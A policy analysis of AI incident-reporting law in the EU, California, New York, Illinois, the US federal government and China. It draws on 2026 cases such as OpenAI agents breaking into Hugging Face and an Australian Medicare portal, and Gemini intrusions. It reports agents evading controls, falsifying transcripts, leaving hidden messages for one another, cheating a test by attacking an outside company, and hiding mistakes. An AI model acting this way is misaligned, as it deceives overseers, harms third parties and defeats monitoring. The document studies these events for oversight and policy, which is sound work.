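Critics object that the rules are written for one system that causes one event. Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system", while the OECD refers to "one or more AI systems". The difference matters most for causation. The Commission's draft uses a version of the "but for" test, under which a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not otherwise have happened. If any one of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face had been missing, the attack would almost certainly still have happened, so no single agent meets the test.

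Treating all the agents as one system works in that case, since OpenAI built and ran them all, but it fails when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose one company's purchasing agent and another's pricing agent push each other into a series of absurd trades that ruins a small supplier. Each provider could examine its own agent, find that the agent had responded normally to its inputs, and honestly conclude that there was nothing to report. A regulator would have some room to disagree because of the word "indirectly", but neither provider has the other's logs.

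The reporting duties can cover some harm that builds up over many small events. The Commission's draft treats a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender as a reportable infringement of rights, so the provider doesn't have to identify a particular day when something went wrong. The Code of Practice also lets companies put several similar incidents into one report. That would suit the German wiki, where 3,103 separate reports would have been useless. But a provider whose customers run the software on their own computers may never see enough of the results to notice a pattern.

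### The complaint that the terms are vague

Companies complain that words such as "serious", "indirectly" and "undue delay" are vague, and the Commission's draft gives them some grounds. It lists a single loan refused because of a faulty credit score as an example of indirect harm, but elsewhere it limits reports about fundamental rights to large-scale interference. So one refused loan is probably not reportable, though a bank's software supplier might well report it out of caution.

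The usual defence of vague thresholds is that companies can stay just below precise ones, as happened with the American breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Allowing incomplete first reports also makes vagueness less of a problem, since a company that is unsure can send a short notice and correct it later. This works only if the authorities treat corrections as normal. Regnier's insistence that reports be precise and faithful referred to the measures a company proposes, which it can describe exactly while still unsure what went wrong.

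After the wiki case, OpenAI complained that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to PYMNTS. That isn't quite right for serious incidents, since the EU's template had been available for about ten months by then. The complaint is fair for the much larger number of cases in which an agent ignores its limits and does little or no damage, because the EU defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. Most of what the AI Office asked about in November started with agents leaving their test environments.

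## Reporting duties in the United States and China

California's reporting law, SB 53, clearly covers unreleased models, which is where the EU's AI Act is weakest. But it defines a reportable incident so narrowly that none of the year's breakouts by AI agents clearly qualified, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same definition. Congress has not created a general duty to report. In China, the duty to report depends on whether there is unlawful content or network damage, rather than on what a model did.

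### Who must report under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to *frontier developers*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and later fine-tuning counts towards it.

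Every frontier developer has to report, but the Act sets a penalty only for *large* ones, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report a fatal accident, and owe no fine under the Act. Such a start-up is hardly one of the smaller companies "behind the frontier" that legislators wanted to avoid burdening.

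Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, have no duty to report, but they can report anything alarming through the same channel as the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a *critical safety incident*. There are four kinds, each with a condition attached.

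| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | A person dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | A person dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

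A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so an attack that only reduced the victim's market value by $1 billion would not qualify.

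The conditions exclude some events that a government would badly want to know about. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that a foreign state could steal a frontier model's weights without the developer having to report it. The theft becomes reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the developer may be unable to link the harm to the theft.

Most everyday harm is also excluded. If a person dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the developer probably does not have to report the death, because the developer did not lose control of the model in any ordinary sense.

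### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell short

Mission Local reported that California considered the July break-in below its threshold. This is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident in the statute. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes. But they did not injure anyone, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

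The provision on deception fits more closely. According to LawAI, some of the agents spoofed their own transcripts. Developers use transcripts to check what their agents have done. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which suggests that the company took the danger seriously. But cheating on a test does not obviously bring agents closer to causing 50 deaths. California's conclusion is defensible, though a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report. LawAI complains that no developer can make this judgement with confidence.

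LawAI notes that public information does not confirm whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the internal research model that did most of the work in the incident. If not, SB 53 would not require a report about that model however much harm it did, although GPT-5.6 Sol might still have brought the incident within the law. As developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computation, more models that are dangerous in this way could fall below the threshold.

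### Deadlines, contents and access

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's shorter deadline, for emergencies, is of limited use because in most cases it starts only after somebody has been hurt. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and losing control of a model counts as one only when it causes death or injury. Suppose an agent takes control of the valves at a chemical plant but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Neither deadline has started, unless the agent also deceived its developer. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

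The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer does not have to identify the cause or the victims. It may send an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must submit a final report. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation.

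The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. They have no clear authority to warn other developers whose systems might fail in the same way. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim about an incident.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the public gets an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If developers report only incidents that meet the definition, the first summary may cover almost none.

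Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials could have learned something about the research model from these summaries before July. The weakness, according to LawAI, is that developers decide which assessments to conduct, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less carefully.

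SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, but only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### California's plans to widen the definition

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order gave officials two months to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". A governor can't rewrite a statute by order, so the current definition stands until legislators amend it. SB 53 provides for an annual review of the terms that determine which developers it covers, such as "frontier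 model", but not of what they must report.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that they would cut the 15-day limit to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

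A 48-hour limit would add little burden if the first report stayed as short as it is now. It would also have made a difference in other cases if the definition had covered them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

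LawAI has published much more detailed proposals. Its first priority is to require developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they considered important for public safety, public health or national security.

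The table compares the results for several cases. California alleges the 20 September escape in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

| Case | SB 53 now | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Below the threshold, in the state's view | Reportable |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a software registry, with packages, some built to steal credentials (May 2026) | Probably not reportable | Reportable as a cyberattack |
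| Agent escapes during a training run and uses an outside chatbot (20 September 2026) | Probably not reportable | Reportable as circumvention of controls |
| Foreign state steals unreleased weights | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable |
| Claude's false homicide tip | Not reportable | Reportable if Anthropic considers it important for public safety |
| Death after months of chatbot conversations | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the developer considers it important for public health |

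LawAI would apply the reporting duty to developers instead of individual models, so a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, however little computation went into them. The Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation, compel records and testimony, and bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. Large developers would replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on every type of catastrophic risk. The office could also send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to a reported weakness. This seems the most valuable change after the new definition, because one company's report could then protect the others.

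LawAI also wants to require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage them from deliberately not looking. Deliberately not looking is also a problem under the EU's rules.

### The case for a narrow law

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written soon after Newsom signed SB 53, argues that the state should base rules on demonstrated risks, and that disclosure leaves companies more room to experiment than technical requirements do. It also warns that reporting can become a formality, since large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and that officials could end up with paperwork that hides the real risks.

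That concern applies to LawAI's proposal. "Circumvention of its developer's controls" has no minimum seriousness, so it could cover an agent getting around a minor restriction on which files it may open. A company running tens of thousands of agents might see this every day. Adding the word "significant", as three federal agencies did in their definition of a control incident, would reduce the number of reports but bring back the uncertainty that LawAI wants to remove. Letting developers group similar events in one report, as the EU's code does, would be better.

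The number of serious cases so far seems manageable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the total depends on what OpenAI counted, but a state office could read 80 short reports without much trouble. California apparently learned of more than 50 of these incidents by investigating the company, which is a slow and expensive way to count them.

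The argument for a narrow definition was also stronger in 2025, when breakouts on this scale were mostly hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Reason Foundation proposes a similar test of whether the reports reveal meaningful patterns and help the state respond. A law can't pass that test if nothing clearly meets its definition of an incident.

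The lawsuit raises a different difficulty for a wider law, because what a company discloses can be used against it. The attorney general sued under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The attorney general's case now includes the figure of more than 80, which OpenAI gave to investigators. SB 53 has no safe harbour for companies that report, and the attorney general, who enforces the Act, can also handle the reports. If the law required much more detail, a company's lawyers would have good reason to keep each account as short and plain as possible.

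### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta describe the definitions in both laws as essentially the same as California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
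| In force | 1 January 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The new laws will therefore speed up reports without making many more events reportable. A developer covered by all three laws will probably send its report to California within 72 hours as well, since it gains little by delaying a document that officials elsewhere already have.

The shared definition helps companies. In 2025 Reason Foundation worried that states' rules would diverge, citing a Michigan bill that covered companies based on how much they spent rather than how much computation they used. If California now adopts a wider definition and a 48-hour limit on its own, some of that divergence will return. Developers could still avoid running three separate systems by following the strictest rules everywhere, but they would then send New York and Illinois more than their laws require.

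### The federal government

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when their agents escape containment. Makers of automated vehicles have to report crashes, but that duty covers only their industry. Bills with reporting requirements, including the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had not created a clear general duty to report.

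The White House has begun to demand reports anyway. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models at once and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Hoefer describes the process as covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That scope is broader than the control incidents in the voluntary practices that NIST and two other agencies published the day after the meeting.

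Michael's process could remove some of the delay and confusion of the past few months, because developers would know whom to call and officials could warn others. But no clear reporting statute supports the "must" in this demand. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, and the government has other ways to put pressure on them. A developer that hadn't signed the accord, or that disagreed about what counted as an incident, could refuse more easily than it could under a state law with penalties.

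Choosing a defence official may suit cases with national security implications, such as stolen model weights, but it is less obviously suitable for cases where an agent misleads a local police department. Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help plaintiffs and prosecutors establish what a company knew and when. A federal process that relies on cooperation will have to address this risk early, or companies will report only what they expect to become public.

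The federal process might eventually replace part of California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state law's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, even if that meant sending no reports to California, but failing to meet it would violate SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on companies that opted into it.

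### China

China has separate rules for AI services and for cybersecurity incidents. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are mainly about content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must restrict or cut off that user, keep records, and report to the authorities. The article sets no deadline in hours or days.

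Article 14 covers much that California's law leaves out, since a single unlawful output can trigger a report even if nobody is injured. It also covers speech that is illegal in China but would be protected in many other countries, so a large number of reports would be weak evidence of how safe the models are. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to models that a company develops and keeps in-house. Article 14 would therefore not require a report if a Chinese counterpart of OpenAI's research model escaped.

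The cybersecurity rules set much shorter deadlines. Since 1 November 2025, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures have required operators of critical information infrastructure to report significant incidents to their regulator and the police within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first. It must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

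China's reporting duty starts at the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher, though the two laws cover different events. The Chinese measures cover damage to networks and data from any cause, including human error and faulty software, whether or not AI was involved.

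In a case like July's, the duty to report would therefore fall mainly on the company whose network the agents entered. That company would have four hours to report the attack, though it might be unable to trace it. The developer would have to report serious damage to its own systems, which might include the takeover of an internal server, but the measures do not specifically require it to report what its agents did to anyone else. It might therefore have no deadline for reporting the attack, even though it holds the agents' logs.

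Unlike SB 53, the measures let the authorities reduce or waive an operator's penalty if it had reasonable protections in place, reported as required and did its best to limit the damage. An operator that causes serious harm by reporting late, leaving things out or concealing an incident faces heavier punishment. The authorities decide case by case, so a company can't be sure of leniency when it files a report.

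## How incidents are investigated and disclosed

Reporting laws set deadlines but give companies little help in working out what an AI agent did. The US government's most detailed advice on this is ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 in the document that defines control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the practices are meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was such an agent. The table is based on the summary in National Law Review.

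| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Trained staff and clear procedures | Expect agents to find weaknesses, hold drills, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning and actions as well as the network |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Save what an investigator will need, stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
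| Recover | 7. Verified restart | Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with victims, meet legal duties, and publish as early as feasible |

### Detecting an incident and saving the evidence

An operator may learn of an incident from an alarm while it is happening, or months later from a search through old records. Developers found several of the best-known cases of 2026 through such searches. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026). Two of the affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Victims therefore can't be relied on to raise the alarm, although Hugging Face did.

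A search like this works only if someone has kept the records. The agencies advise operators to save the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, network logs, and actions that the system blocked. Investigators need the model itself because an AI system can act differently each time it meets the same situation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 named this variability as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. With the model and its environment, an investigator can run the agent a hundred times to see how often it misbehaves, while a log shows only what it did once.

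Cleaning up after an incident can destroy evidence. On 6 July, the day after responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server's software. Wijk and colleagues report that this erased the messages agents had been leaving there for one another, and that they later saw only one transcript from before the wipe. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. The seventh practice is meant to prevent such a repeat. Replaying the old incident before the restart would probably have shown that agents could still leave each other messages.

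Agents may also falsify records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained faked commands, though every case they found was a small and obvious experiment. The agencies recommend logs that agents can't tamper with, human checks of the key facts, and a second analysis by models from a different family. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar would also use the logs of the system the agent entered, since the agent doesn't write those, and treat the agent's own account as only a claim. Reconstructing the whole event usually requires both the developer's record of the agent's reasoning and the victim's record of what the agent did in their system, which is a practical reason to tell victims early.

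Lawyers writing in National Law Review point out that keeping so much material may conflict with a company's data deletion schedule and privacy obligations, and they advise resolving this before an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its guidance on logs to cover AI evidence.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in itself and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. It also let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report and the outsiders' 91-page report both came out on 26 August. The outsiders, Wijk and colleagues, had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

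The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is a good way to learn how an attack unfolded, but it can miss agents that were doing something else. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

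They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000.

The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to researchers after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out some obvious experiments, such as giving the model solvable versions of the same tasks to see whether it would still cheat.

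The three investigators also had far more text than they could read in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. For example, the analysis didn't make clear that one agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that Sol was lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a different model family, as the agencies later advised, would have reduced this risk.

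### What it concluded, and what nobody has answered

Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to broken test questions. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents stuck on these programs looked for ways to cheat. This led them to a shared software store, where they noticed one another. OpenAI had given some of them enough budget to run for days, so the ones that met could organise large projects. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model and 5 per cent were Sol.

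The agents had soon worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, but some 700 agents attacked another company, apparently in large part to get past it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

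This convincingly explains what triggered the agents' behaviour, but not why they were disposed to respond that way. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had earlier proposed for any investigation of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Other developers would probably learn most from an answer about training, because they can avoid a faulty test much more easily than a faulty training method. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from each other, but the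 investigators had no mandate to follow this up.

They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They did not examine what agents did inside OpenAI's network after 13 July, or whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning to 30, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive", and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, with a law to compel it if companies refuse. The limits on scope seem a bigger problem than the cuts, because the investigators had no equivalent remedy for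 questions they had agreed not to ask. For the cuts, they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where they marked a gap.

### Telling the people affected

Under the eighth practice, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those whose systems were used only to reach the final target. Two cases made public a few weeks before the practices show how badly notification can go.

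Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

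OpenAI said it spent the four weeks before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That would justify delaying a full account, but a short warning in August would have let Services Australia start looking for the security hole a month earlier, before anyone else used it. The government also lost time. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day, and that the minister responsible admitted the agency could handle it better. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols weren't good enough.

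Google's case began in May, when a company called Irregular was testing how well Gemini could attack a simulated business. The test was supposed to be offline but was not. Gemini guessed a password and entered a real company with the same name as the fictional target, then got into two more using credentials it found in public online repositories. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* reports that Irregular told developers about the breaches in late July. Google confirmed the breaches involving Gemini on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, but gave no dates.

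The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary. According to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms Gemini AI breached three real companies*, Google's reasons were that Gemini had done no damage and that the episode resembled a bug bounty. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, replied that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Google's comparison is weak because a company with a bounty programme has invited people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not invited Gemini.

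Google also said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the systems were real. If so, that was a good reason to publish. In similar tests, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it had reached a real company's data, and knowing why one model stopped and the other didn't could help other developers.

Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single faulty test scenario. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each announced their own part of the problem, so the public could easily have mistaken it for several unrelated failures. SC Media's commentator argues that contracts should require a testing company to keep a record of each run's configuration, so that it can tell every affected customer when it discovers a mistake.

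### Telling governments and the public

The ninth practice is to make every report the law requires, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to explain what the agent did without permission and why, because a conventional security report might describe only the damage. *The Vanguard USA* adds that a bill in the US Senate would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

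NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal notification to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and officials. Developers need both, because a rival company would not normally learn how to design a better test from a government notice about a break-in.

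Developers have the most discretion over the tenth practice, publication. OpenAI knew about its agents' activity on the German wiki but chose not to announce it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company later said that it did not consider the activity a security incident and that it resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other cases, including the one at RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot had also reported incidents months after they happened.

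On 16 September the company published a policy, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can flag a case in which a model departed from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

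| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor technical investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, including cases that affect outsiders | No fixed time |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been in the last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach probably belonged there too, which would explain why the six reports omitted it even though OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" in such cases, according to Tom's Hardware.

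So the policy has a target date for an agent that hid a mistake from its user, but none for an agent that broke into a government website. This makes some sense, since an early announcement could draw attackers to a security hole the victim has not yet fixed. But a private warning to the victim carries no such risk, and OpenAI could commit to sending one within a day or two.

The six reports covered models that concealed mistakes, put files on the internet so they could cite them, and wrote instructions for later versions of themselves. The oldest case was from October 2025. OpenAI warned that the set was not comprehensive and did not show the full range of severity or how often models misbehave. The six reports are still more than most developers have published about behaviour that harmed nobody.

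### Three delays

The delay between the event and the news in these cases has three parts: the time the developer took to detect the event, the time it then took to tell those affected, and the time that passed before the public heard. Considering these separately is more useful than focusing on the total delay, as public critics tend to do.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
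|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | 29 days (to 10 September) | 14 days (to 24 September) |
| Gemini intrusions | About two to three months (May to late July, when Irregular told Google) | No date given | Unknown, but publication came seven to eight weeks after Google learned of the intrusions |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days (to 7 October) | 2 days (to 9 October) |

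The Medicare dates are in Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and reports from other outlets put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days, but that figure seems to mix the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when either country's time is used for both dates.

Detection was the longest stage in both cases with complete dates, taking more than half of the total time for Medicare and nearly nine-tenths for Philadelphia. If a law had required notification within a day of detection, Services Australia would have heard four weeks sooner and the Philadelphia police about a week sooner, but they would still have waited roughly eight and ten weeks, respectively. Only better monitoring, by the developer or the victim, can shorten the time to detection. Australia's investigation is also examining why government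 systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster, ten days after it began, largely because the victim had noticed the attack and disclosed it first.

A delay before publication can be justified, and the developer isn't always responsible for it. The Australian government, which announced the Medicare breach, had worried that OpenAI would announce it before officials were ready. Google's delay is harder to defend because the company had decided not to publish at all.

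### Why a frank report is risky for the company

A useful incident report describes which warnings a company missed and what it should have done differently. This helps other developers, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's lawsuit already uses a figure that OpenAI gave to investigators. The Medicare case carries a similar risk, as ITPro reports that OpenAI is giving the affected organisations technical information to help them investigate while an Australian taskforce considers whether the breach was a criminal offence.

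The ten practices do not resolve this. A National Law Review article notes that the agencies did not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of evidence. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This is ordinary legal advice, but it conflicts with the eighth practice, because a company that gives a privileged report to outsiders can lose the privilege. Lawyers may therefore be most reluctant to release the most instructive document about an incident.

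The practices could increase legal risk. The same lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary. A company that records in detail how it departed from them would then be creating evidence against itself. It would be in a worse position than a company that had investigated less thoroughly, unless a court questioned why the second company had so few records.

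### Proposals to get more out of investigations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations to legislators. They would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an AI agent to its operator, and plan fixes that someone then checks. Lessons from incidents would be shared across the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, Kara also recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some penalties when it reports.

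The argument for requiring reports of near misses is that the law otherwise requires a report only after damage has occurred. Agents first gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store on 26 June, 15 days before they attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses might have prompted outsiders to ask hard questions before the evaluations resumed.

The main objection to reporting near misses is the burden. OpenAI's summer review covered billions of runs, so if even one run in a million involved a near miss, the company would have thousands to report. Most would be trivial, and an official could easily overlook an important one. The agencies' definition of a near miss would filter out some of these. Developers could report the rest as totals by type and give full accounts only of the few that came closest to harm.

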